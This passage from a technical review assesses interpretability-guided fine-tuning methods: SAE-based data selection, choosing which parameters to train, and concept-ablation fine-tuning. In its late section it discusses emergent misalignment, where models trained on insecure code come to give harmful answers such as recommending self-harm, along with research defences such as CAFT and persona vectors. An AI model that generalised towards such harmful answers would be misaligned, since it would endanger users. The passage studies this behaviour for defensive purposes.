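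Whether that step needs an SAE is less certain. When the researchers looked for shifted dimensions in the raw activations, the worked examples identified far fewer of the right ones, which favours using an SAE. The correlation also depended on the SAE. In Gemma, it was 0.78 with an SAE that had about 13 active features at a time and 0.65 with one that had 109. Another SAE of the same model may not contain the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that only 29% of the features closely matched when they trained on a tenth of the data.

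### Mixing in data for the subjects at risk

Zhang and colleagues also used the score to choose what to add to the training data. They added a total of 220 examples to LIMO from engineering, Qwen's most affected subject, and law, one of its least affected. The questions came from a half of MMLU-Pro that they did not use for testing. The answers were Qwen's own from before fine-tuning, so the extra data trained the model to answer as it had before.

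More engineering examples clearly improved the engineering score, while more law examples had little effect on the law score. When the two subjects' shares matched the ratio of their scores, the model did well on both, but its mathematics score was slightly lower, at 80.1% instead of 81.3%.

This is a sensible use of the score because the direction of a change matters less when the aim is to prevent it. But the test was easy, since the researchers chose the two subjects after seeing the results of fine-tuning and compared the final mixture with no extra data. A developer without the score would probably divide the 220 examples equally, or fine-tune once and add data for whatever got worse. The score has to beat both strategies across many subjects before we can say it chooses data well.

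### Why the forecast fails for reinforcement learning

The researchers repeated the procedure with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on another set of mathematics problems. This time the score was only weakly related to the changes. The worked examples had identified few of the features that training shifted. When the researchers used the features that had shifted, the relationship was strong again.

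So the second step of the method still worked, but the first step failed. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is hard to know which examples to put in the prompt when there are no given answers to imitate. The model's own successful attempts may look quite different from a textbook solution, so one could try using those attempts as the examples. Until something like this works, a developer needs the trained model to compute the score, and the score only spares her from testing that model on each subject.

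### Choosing examples by the features they activate

*From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses features to choose training examples. Its method, Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS), finds a feature that helps the model with a task, then trains the model on the examples that most strongly activate that feature.

1. **Frequency filter.** They run the model on a small set of task examples and record the SAE features at one position, the colon just before the answer begins. They keep features that are active in at least, say, 80% of the examples. Fewer than one feature in a thousand passes.
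2. **Causal filter.** For each remaining feature, they steer the model along the feature's direction just enough to double its contribution to the residual stream. They measure the average change in the task score on a validation set and keep the k features that raise it most.
3. **Scoring.** They score every candidate example x by adding up the strengths z_f of those features at the same position:

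   S(x) = Σ z_f(x),

   and train on the top half.

By default k is 1, so the method ranks tens of thousands of examples by the strength of one feature at one punctuation mark, the colon. If that feature has strengths of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0 on four questions, the developer keeps the first and third. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the colon cannot depend on the answer that follows. The ranking therefore depends only on the questions, even though the model will learn to imitate the solutions.

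Shi and colleagues found the features in instruction-tuned versions of three models, then fine-tuned the corresponding base models. They scored mathematics on MATH-500 by pass@8, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. They scored summaries by ROUGE-1, the word overlap with a reference summary, and translations into Chinese by COMET, a learned measure of quality.

| Task and model | Before training | Random half | All data | Half chosen by IGDS |
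|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 29.2 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 40.8 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 58.7 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| Summaries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.439 | 0.450 | 0.452 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.011 | 0.254 | 0.260 | 0.261 |
| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 0.312 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| Translation, Gemma-2-2B | 26.92 | 62.92 | 65.93 | 68.14 |
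| Translation, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.11 | 70.78 | 77.68 | 78.45 |
| Translation, Qwen3-8B | 81.30 | 82.61 | 82.71 | 83.07 |

The 17.4% gain over training on all the data, reported in the paper's abstract, is a relative figure for the top row, where the score rose by 5.6 points. The other eight relative gains over the full data range from 0.2% to 3.4%. On MATH-500, Qwen's 0.3-point gain is fewer than two problems out of 500. A single score on that test has a sampling error of about 2 points, so of the three mathematics gains, only Gemma's clearly exceeds that error.

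IGDS compares more favourably with a random half, which it beat in all nine comparisons, including by 8.6 points for Gemma in mathematics and 7.7 points for Llama in translation. It also beat three other selection methods, based on the model's loss, the difficulty of the instructions and the variety of the text. Nine wins out of nine are unlikely to be luck alone, but the size of each win is uncertain because the table gives only one number for each random half, with no error bars, and a different random half might have scored higher or lower.

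Halving the training data is useful if an SAE already exists. Selecting the mathematics data for Llama took 2.5 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for selection by loss. For Qwen, however, Shi and colleagues had to train their own SAEs for seven layers, which took about seven days per layer on a high-end GPU. They attribute the small gains in Qwen to covering only those layers. That explanation is doubtful because they had SAEs for every layer of Llama, and most of its gains over training on the full data were also small.

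### Whether the chosen feature explains the gain

Shi and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that the selected feature matters. In Gemma, the same mathematics feature ranked first whichever of three datasets they used to find it. Skipping the causal filter lowered the mathematics score from 37.8 to 33.0. Among models trained on different selections of data, those in which the feature was more active after training scored higher.

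The translation results fit less well. If the causal filter identifies what the model needs to learn, features with larger steering effects should select better training data, but the order was reversed. Doubling the best feature raised the score by 1.1 points in Gemma, 5.0 in Llama and 8.3 in Qwen, while training on the selected data beat training on the full data by 2.2, 0.8 and 0.4 points respectively. The comparison is confounded by differences in how much each model still had to learn, but it does not support the idea that steering effects forecast training effects.

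Using the best five features instead of the best one did not help either. Gemma's mathematics score dropped to 31.8, slightly below its score after training on all the data, and its translation score dropped to the level reached by training on a random half. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker features add noise. If they chose to use one feature because of these test scores, the results in the table are also somewhat inflated.

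The feature may have more to do with giving an answer than with reasoning. When the researchers doubled the mathematics feature, words such as "answer" and "final" became more frequent. A base model that has never learned to follow instructions can improve a great deal by learning to finish a solution and state the result in the expected form. Questions that strongly activate such a feature might teach that form well. Selecting them would still be useful, but less so for a model that already knows the form. Repeating the experiment on the instruction-following versions could test this.

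None of this shows that the method improves transfer, because the tests measure the task that the model trained on, although sometimes with questions from another source. Shi and colleagues also tested Gemma's general knowledge with MMLU, and the choice of training data hardly affected the score. The original model scored 54.1%. After mathematics training, it scored 53.3% with IGDS and 53.8% with either a random half or all of the data. After translation training, it scored 54.1% with IGDS and about 53% with the other two.

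### Choosing examples for variety

An older approach uses SAE features to select a varied dataset. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 131,072 features and counted a feature as present in an example if its strength was above 10. Their greedy method goes through the examples from longest instruction to shortest and adds each one that has at least one feature missing from the examples already chosen. At the end of the list, it clears the record of features and repeats the process on the remaining examples until it has enough. A second version adds an example only if it repeats less than 80% of the features already covered.

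They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the selected examples and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a certain word three times. One rival method, #InsTag, labels the intentions behind each instruction and looks for new labels. Another takes the longest instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model followed every instruction under strict marking.

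| Dataset and number of examples | Longest instructions | #InsTag | SAE, greedy | SAE, 80% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 30.3 | 22.4 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | 27.4 | – | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 29.8 |
| WizardLM, 5,000 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 33.5 |

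Training on all the data gave 36.2% for Alpaca and 35.5% for WizardLM. On WizardLM, 3,000 examples chosen by the greedy method did nearly as well as all 70,000. On Alpaca, the best selection in the table scored about 6 points lower than the full dataset.

The column for the longest instructions is the most important comparison, because both SAE methods begin by sorting on length. Choosing the longest instructions beats the greedy method in two of the six rows. Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features active in it, so a search for new features will tend to favour long examples even without the sorting. The SAE does seem to help with 1,000 Alpaca examples and with 3,000 WizardLM examples, where the greedy method leads by more than 6 points. Elsewhere the differences are close to the sampling error, which is about 2 points on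 a test of this size.

The difference was much larger in a separate comparison in which a language model judged the answers. The model trained on the greedy selection of 5,000 WizardLM examples won 19.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the model trained on the #InsTag selection won 3.4%. This result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because the #InsTag model did slightly better on IFEval.

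The main tables also lack a random-selection baseline, which is a serious omission because *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared a range of earlier methods with five random samples of 10,000 examples, and no method consistently beat them by more than 1%. Most fell within the range of the random samples, and a few did worse than the worst one. A method based on SAEs could still beat random selection, but beating other selection methods is not enough to show that it does.

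### Tests by other researchers

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, build on the work on variety but do not rerun it. Their own method also takes into account how strongly a feature is active. It ranks features by

importance = average strength × length of the feature's direction / entropy of its nonzero strengths,

so that a feature ranks high if it is common, strong and steady. The method then selects the examples that express the top features most. One advantage is that the model with the SAE can be different from the model that the developer wants to train.

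They selected 100 examples with an SAE and compared this with random selection and with two methods that use no SAE. GRAPE selects answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and S2L selects examples based on how a small model's loss on them changes during training. All figures are averages over three runs. Qwen3-8B won 13.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with the SAE selection, 12.0% with the random one, 15.6% with GRAPE and 14.8% with S2L. On a set of standard benchmarks, it scored 41.2% with the SAE selection, 40.8% with the random one and about 41.1% with each of the other two methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE selection scored lower than the random one on the benchmarks (23.7% against 24.1%). It had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval, but that was only 0.95%, or about three answers out of 300.

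The same four features ranked as most important for both of the datasets that Swift and Psounis used, and the available descriptions include "possessive 's" and "numbers after quotes". They warn that these descriptions are poorly verified. Still, a formula that favours common and steady features will naturally select punctuation features, because almost every text contains punctuation. This undermines one of the main reasons for using an SAE, which was to let people see what the selection is based on.

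*IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the one independent test of an SAE selector for reinforcement learning. It groups SAE features into 256 clusters, with labels such as "polynomial-root algebra", and chooses mathematics problems that cover many of them. The model first attempts each problem eight times. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, GRPO gets no training signal from the problem, because it compares attempts with one another. The method therefore favours kinds of problem on which the model often fails but sometimes succeeds. *IRDS* reports beating the strongest competing method by about 4 points on two Qwen models and by 0.5 points on a Llama model.

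The advantage almost vanished when another group ran the method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a different set of problems (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Teach the Way It Thinks*). The method averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 49.9% and 50.0% for two gradient-based selectors and 49.5% for training on all the data. The change of model and data may explain some of the difference. Jing and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of this one.

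Their own method has the most encouraging results for reinforcement learning. A small model attempts each problem, and the researchers compute the gradient that training on those attempts would produce, then project it onto the SAE's feature directions to see which features the training would change. This takes more compute than reading activations, but it provides the information that the transferability score could not get from worked examples. They keep problems with strong gradients that do not duplicate one another, add those that the small model always fails, and use SAE features to group the problems and order them from easy to hard.

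Trained on about 43% of the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6%, 3.1 points more than with ordinary training on all of it. It also needed 42% fewer training steps to reach a set accuracy. Part of the gain comes from AIME, a test of 30 competition problems, where the model solved two more than with ordinary training. Without AIME, the gain is 2.4 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 60.0% to 61.9%, while a method that orders problems by the geometry of the raw activations reached 61.4%.

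Much of this improvement may come from the order of the problems. Sorting them by the dataset's difficulty labels, which requires no access to the model, gave the smaller model a score of 50.6%, higher than any method that only selects data. A developer with such labels should try sorting by them before checking whether the SAE adds enough to justify training one.

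## Whether locating a mechanism shows which parameters to train

After choosing training data, a developer still has to decide which of the model's parameters to train. One approach, called "locate, then tune", is to score the model's components by their causal effect on the task, train the highest-ranked ones and freeze the rest. If the scores are good, she trains far fewer parameters and leaves the ones that support other abilities unchanged.

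Training only a few parameters can have these benefits whichever ones a researcher picks. To show that the scores help, she has to compare her choice with the same number of randomly chosen parameters.

### Scoring every component at once

The kind of patching used in the box-tracking study measures a component's effect directly. It copies the component's activation from a run on a corrupted prompt, such as "12 − 7 =", into a run on the clean prompt, "12 + 7 =", and records how much the output changes. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so scoring them all this way takes 1,024 extra runs for each pair of prompts.

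Attribution patching estimates all these effects together:

effect of a ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂f/∂a.

Here a is the component's activation, f is a measure of the output such as the loss, and ∂f/∂a is the rate at which f changes with a. One forward pass on each of the two prompts records the activations of every component. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, then gives ∂f/∂a for every component. These three passes are enough however many components the model has.

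The estimate is approximate because it treats f as a straight line. Suppose f = a², and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at the clean value is 6, which gives an estimate of 6 × 2 = 12, and the slope at the corrupted value is 2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. The average slope between the two values is 4, which gives the correct effect of 4 × 2 = 8. This is why Wang and colleagues averaged gradients in their circuit search.

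Even exact importance scores can be a poor guide to training, because they identify what drives the model's present behaviour, and better behaviour may depend on something else. In the marker model from the hospital example, removing the marker from an ill patient's scan changes the model's output by 0.8, and removing the lesion changes it by 0.2. A developer who trains only the top-ranked weight will therefore train the marker's weight. Even on a balanced set of scans, she will reach at most 75% accuracy, because the output for a lesion without a marker is still 0.2, below the threshold. She can reach 100% if she trains both weights.

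### Tuning a few attention heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, choose attention heads with a short training run instead of a causal score.

1. They multiply the output z of every head by 1 + A, where A is a vector of learned scaling factors that start close to zero. They train only these factors on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small, and select the heads with the largest factors.
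2. They discard the scaling factors and learn a vector v for each selected head, which the model adds to the head's output: z ← z + v. The original weights stay frozen throughout.

They learned vectors for about 3% of the heads in three models, using at most 500 examples per task. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, MQuAKE asks about the consequences of an invented fact, and CLUTRR asks about family relationships. To test the selection step, they also learned vectors for random heads and for heads whose activations best let a probe tell right answers from wrong ones. These are the average accuracies over the three models.

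| Heads trained | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Chosen by probe | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Chosen by scaling factors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Randomly chosen heads provide 31 of the 35 points of improvement, and choosing heads by their scaling factors adds the other 4. Choosing heads this way helps most on TruthfulQA and makes almost no difference on CLUTRR. The chosen heads do seem partly specific to the task, because using heads chosen for a different task lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B those heads could do worse than random ones.

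LoFiT's main advantage is that it trains fewer parameters. With 10% of the heads, it trained about 12,000 parameters in Llama 2-7B, compared with 4.2 million for LoRA. Averaged over the tasks above, LoFiT did slightly better than LoRA on both Llama models and slightly worse on Gemma-7B. On a further set of commonsense and mathematics tests, it scored 1.3 points lower than LoRA on both Llama models. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, it did better than LoRA with 100 or fewer training examples.

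Yin and colleagues also trained a chat version of Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA and tested how this affected its scores on two other sets of factual questions and on MMLU. The average score was 60.0% before training, 60.5% after LoFiT and 58.8% after LoRA. They think LoFiT does less damage because it changes few parameters. If so, training randomly chosen heads might do just as little damage, but this test did not include them.

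### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. The rank is the number of columns in B. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires more trainable parameters. Developers usually give every layer the same rank, but Wang and colleagues gave a higher rank to the layers whose circuits change most during fine-tuning.

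CircuitLoRA first needs a completed fine-tune. It compares the circuits before and after that fine-tune, adds up the changes in edge scores within each layer, and selects the five layers with the largest totals. It then fine-tunes the original pretrained model with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 in the other 19. The control gives the higher rank to five random layers instead. The table also shows ordinary LoRA with rank 16 in every layer, which trains slightly more parameters than either CircuitLoRA or the control. The scores are accuracies for Pythia-1.4B, each averaged over five runs.

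| Task | Same rank everywhere | Higher rank in random layers | Higher rank in chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Two-step problems | 61.1 | 62.3 | 67.2 |

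The chosen layers also did better than random ones on four other ranges of addition and subtraction. Across all ten tasks, their average lead was about 4 points.

Part of this lead may come from the learning rates, which were set separately for the chosen layers. For number sequences, where the lead over random layers was largest at 10.5 points, the chosen layers had twice the learning rate of the other layers. For multiplication and division, where the lead was only 0.5 points, they had a lower rate than the other layers. The paper does not give the rates for the random layers, so it is unclear whether the control had the same advantage.

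The need for a completed fine-tune is also a practical problem, because by then the developer already has a trained model. For the two-step problems, Wang and colleagues also chose layers using the merged circuits of the two simpler tasks. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers. A developer might be able to reuse circuits from earlier training runs when a new task combines familiar tasks. All the tests used the same kinds of problem as the training data, so they do not show whether the chosen layers improve out-of-distribution performance.

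### Locating a fact and editing it

LoFiT and CircuitLoRA both choose which parameters to train by observing what a preliminary training run changes. To avoid that run, a developer would have to locate the mechanism in the pretrained model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps for changing a single fact. It located facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using a method called causal tracing.

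1. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability drops to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved MLP activations at one token in several neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in probability:

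   tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, restored layers) − p(Seattle | noise).

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success by how far the edit closed the gap between the false answer's original probability and 1:

success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

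"Does Localization Inform Editing?" reports edits to 652 facts in GPT-J, with nine layers tried for each. If the location of a fact showed where to edit it, edits would work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

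ROME's high success rate makes this result look stronger than it is. The average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so apart from the difference between the last layer and the others, there was very little variation for tracing to predict.

Hase and colleagues also tested a case closer to a developer's problem, ordinary fine-tuning of a single MLP layer with a limit on how far each weight could move. The choice of layer explained less of the variation here (75.6%), and the tracing effect still added only 0.2 percentage points. It added the same amount to predictions of whether the new answer carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, though the choice of layer did not predict this well either. Even for erasing a fact, where one would most expect its location to matter, tracing added at most 0.3 points. The largest addition in any of their main tests was 3.2 points, for an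 artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing.

Their proposed explanation is that a change in one layer can override information from other layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so many layers could supply a given fact, even if only some do in the original model. This means tracing can correctly identify where a model stores a fact and still be a poor guide to changing it.

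### How far the objection applies to fine-tuning

The single-layer fine-tuning results show that the objection applies beyond ROME, but they concern one fact at a time. Training almost any single layer can teach a model one new answer. Arithmetic has to work for numbers that were not in the training data, and it depends on components in several layers working together, so fewer choices of which parameters to train may work. Hase and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to short factual prompts and a small set of methods and models.

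A developer chooses which parameters to train for a whole task, not for each example. Averaged over many facts, causal tracing points to early layers, and editing those layers with ROME works well. The average may therefore be a reasonable guide, even though differences between individual facts are not.

The LoFiT experiments provide some direct evidence about fine-tuning. Choosing heads by probing the pretrained model helped a little. These heads beat random heads by 2.5 points on average, while heads chosen by a training run beat them by 4 points. But when Yin and colleagues used probes to choose whole layers instead of individual heads, the average was about 2 points lower than with random heads. Both selections used probe scores, so the results don't settle whether causal scores would do better.

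### Forecasting a mechanism that does not exist yet

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, raise a more basic problem. If a model cannot yet do a task, it has no mechanism for that task to locate. A developer who ranks its components anyway may freeze the ones that the new skill will need. Chen and colleagues therefore try to forecast each component's attribution score in the fine-tuned model:

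future effect ≈ E(θ) + ½ [ S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ) ] · KΔθ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's present weights, and E(θ) is the component's attribution patching score with those weights.
- Δθ is the change in the weights during a trial fine-tune, which makes one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the usual learning rate.
- K is how many times further the full fine-tune will move the weights in the same direction. The final weights should then be about θ + KΔθ.
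- S is the gradient of the component's score with respect to the weights, or how fast the score changes as the weights move. The formula averages S at the start and the end of training, then multiplies the average by the total change in the weights.

For example, suppose the present scores of heads P and Q are 1.0 and 0.1. For each step of the same size as the trial, P's score grows by 0.01 at both the start and the end of training, while Q's grows by 0.02 at the start and 0.06 at the end, an average of 0.04. Over K = 50 steps, the forecast is 1.0 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.5 for P and 0.1 + 50 × 0.04 = 2.1 for Q. A developer who used the forecast would therefore train Q first, even though P has the higher present score.

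Computing S exactly requires second derivatives, which take too much compute in a large model. Chen and colleagues replace them with the difference between the trial model's gradients and the original model's. They also average the forecast over ten values of K, since nobody knows in advance how far training will go.

The main assumption is that fine-tuning continues in the direction of the trial. The paper derives the formula using an operator borrowed from quantum mechanics, but the derivation assumes this fixed direction, so it gives no reason to think that real training follows a straight line. The trial must also be small, because larger trials gave worse forecasts, but trials on one or two examples gave erratic ones.

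Choosing the range for K requires some hindsight. Chen and colleagues found suitable ranges by comparing their forecasts with fully fine-tuned models. Values from 10 to 80 worked well for tasks on which the original model scored close to zero, and values below 10 worked for tasks it could already do fairly well. A developer could use these ranges as a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues also propose using a small network to predict K, but it too learned from fully fine-tuned models.

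In practice, the present score, E(θ), hardly affects the forecast, because even for the highest-ranked components it was at least ten times smaller than the other term. The method therefore depends mostly on how the trial changes the model, much as LoFiT depends on its scaling factors.

### How much the forecast helps

Chen and colleagues either train the top 20% of individual weights in the ranking and freeze the others, or train every component with LoRA and give higher LoRA ranks to the more important ones. The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B on true-or-false logic problems and on arithmetic with numbers of two to five digits. "Trial model" means ordinary attribution patching on the model after the trial fine-tune, without the forecasting formula.

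| Choice of parameters | Logic, top weights | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, top weights | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 99.7 | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 99.6 | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| Present model | 87.5 | 99.8 | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| Trial model | 92.8 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Forecast | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Choosing parameters by locating the mechanism in the present model beat choosing them at random by 12 and 7 points on arithmetic but was no better on logic. The trial fine-tune made a much larger difference. With LoRA, using the trial model's scores reached 99.6% on arithmetic, so the formula could add at most 0.4 points. The formula added much more when the researchers trained individual weights. They also report that on harder arithmetic, with up to seven digits or six operations, accuracy fell steeply with the trial model's scores but held up well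 with the formula's forecast. For an easy task, a developer could probably use the trial fine-tune without the formula.

All the methods scored between 94% and 98% on a set of language-understanding tasks. The forecast scored 96.3% and 97.6% in this comparison, but both scores are exactly ten points lower in the paper's main results, so one of the two tables must contain an error.

The result for training every weight is suspiciously poor. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so guessing would score 14%, and full fine-tuning reached only 15.7%. The experiments used a standard learning rate and number of passes over the data, and a developer who got this result would change these settings before deciding to train fewer weights. The forecast's 83-point lead over full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for the value of localisation, and the random choice is a better baseline.

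The answer options also make the arithmetic questions easier. One question asks for 80 plus 29 and offers 109, 4, 378, 388, 54942 and two strings of nonsense. A model can answer it by estimating the size of the sum, so a score of 100% on such questions does not show that the model has learned a method of addition that would work without the options.

Chen and colleagues compared the forecast's top 50 components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. On four tasks from interpretability research, 28% to 36% of the forecast's components matched, compared with 18% to 24% for those chosen using the current model's scores. On arithmetic, only about 31% matched, yet training with the forecast reached 100% on the task. A model can evidently learn the task well without using the same components as full fine-tuning, much as GPT-J could learn a new fact in layers that did not originally store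 it.

The researchers also tested LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B on arithmetic with five and six operations. They report that their method was still the most accurate of those compared and nearly the fastest in total time, although localisation time rose sharply with model size. They show these results only in a chart, without exact figures, and compare the method with full fine-tuning, random choice and the present model only for Mistral. Every experiment used single-token answers, and they acknowledge that their approach does not yet extend to the long answers found in most fine-tuning data.

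The most relevant measure for transfer is Mistral's average score on general benchmarks after training. It was 61% to 64% with the LoRA version of the forecast, 60% to 62% with CircuitLoRA and 31% to 53% with four other localisation methods. CircuitLoRA also did nearly as well on the arithmetic, at 98.6%. But the paper does not give general scores for the original model or for a random choice of parameters, so a developer cannot tell whether the forecast protected the model's other abilities or LoRA would have done so with any choice of ranks.

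## Whether fine-tuning can be kept from learning the wrong feature

Choosing which parameters to train limits where a model can change, but it doesn't control what the model learns. If every training scan with a lesion also carries the hospital marker, training a few weights can teach the model the marker as easily as training all of them. Several methods try to block one concept while the model trains on unchanged data. Some remove the concept from the activations, some add more of it, and others work through the prompt and need no access to the model's internals.

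### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove the concept. Their method, CAFT, has three steps.

1. The developer collects activations on the training data, or on a fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, and breaks them down into directions. She can use an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.
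2. She reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks the directions that represent concepts the model should not use.
3. She fine-tunes the model while projecting those directions out of its activations. Afterwards she switches the projection off and runs the model normally.

The projection is

h′ = h − AAᵀh,

where the columns of A are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. With a single column, this is the ablation formula from the background section. It also changes the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the layers below receive g − AAᵀg, which has no component along the unwanted directions. So the later layers cannot read the concept there, and the earlier layers get no signal to strengthen it.

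In the hospital example, suppose the target score is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. With the marker projected out during training, the marker model gives an ill patient only 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. Training reduces this error by raising the lesion's weight to 1. Removing the marker only at test time would leave the weights unchanged, so the classifier would call every patient healthy.

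However, the marker's weight gets no gradient while the marker is missing, so it stays at 0.8. When the developer runs the model normally again, a healthy patient with the marker scores 0.8 and gets the wrong diagnosis. The result therefore depends on whether the classifier already relied on the marker before this training.

| Starting weights (marker, lesion) | Training | Final weights | Accuracy in new hospitals |
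|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | none | 0.8, 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | marker projected out | 0.8, 1.0 | 75% |
| 0, 0 | ordinary | 0.5, 0.5 | 75% |
| 0, 0 | marker projected out | 0, 1.0 | 100% |

CAFT can keep a model from learning to rely on a cue, but it does not undo reliance that the model already has. For that, the developer could leave the projection on permanently or penalise the reliance itself. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from Goodfire, take the second course. One version of their penalty adds

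λ (∇s · v)²

to the loss, where v is the direction of the cue and ∇s is the gradient of the model's score s with respect to its activations. In the hospital classifier, ∇s · v is simply the marker's weight. The penalty shrinks it from 0.8 to 0, and the lesion's weight rises to 1 to keep the training error at zero.

In 2024, Samuel Marks, who later co-authored CAFT, and other researchers presented a forerunner of it called SHIFT. In SHIFT, a person looks through the SAE features that a trained classifier relies on and switches off those irrelevant to its task. This works if the remaining features are already strong enough to support the decision. In the marker model they are not, so the classifier would need further training.

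### Tests on insecure code and planted cues

The main test of CAFT uses emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, it sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. This is a useful test because the training data contain no such answers, so a developer who reads them would not expect the problem.

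Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two models on insecure code and looked for directions that were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Projecting these directions out reduced misaligned answers about tenfold overall, and the models still learned to write insecure code. PCA directions reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. SAE directions worked less well here.

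Two controls make the result more convincing. A model that learned less would also misbehave less, so the researchers trained other models on fewer examples for comparison. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models when both groups wrote the same amount of insecure code. Directions that a person chose for their meaning also worked better than random or top-ranked ones, so what the directions represent seems to matter.

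In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of test has another confound. The wanted behaviour is narrow (bad code) and the unwanted one is its broader version (bad behaviour in general), so any method that makes a model generalise less from its training data will look good, even if it would also block generalisation that the developer wants. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who cares about transfer.

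The other two tasks are closer to the hospital marker, because all of the training data contains a spurious cue. In one, the model has to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, but in training that pronoun always matches the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. In the other, the prompt contains two questions on different topics, each with its own set of answers, and the model has to learn which question to ignore. The researchers tested the models on data in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on the pronouns and on most pairs of topics. With CAFT, accuracy rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases, and this time SAE directions did better than PCA.

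CAFT failed where the researchers couldn't isolate the concept. When one task paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns, they found no clean features for two such similar ideas. Choosing directions also takes a lot of manual work, and language models were not yet as good at it as people. The researchers had planted the cues themselves, so they knew roughly what to look for, whereas a developer facing an unknown cue would not. They concede that where good demonstrations of the intended behaviour exist, training on those is probably more effective against emergent misalignment than CAFT, which is for cases where such data are missing.

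### Adding the unwanted trait instead

Preventative steering does the opposite. The developer adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training and takes it away afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery or malice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, explain how to compute the vector for malice. The model answers the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful, and the vector e is the difference between the average activations:

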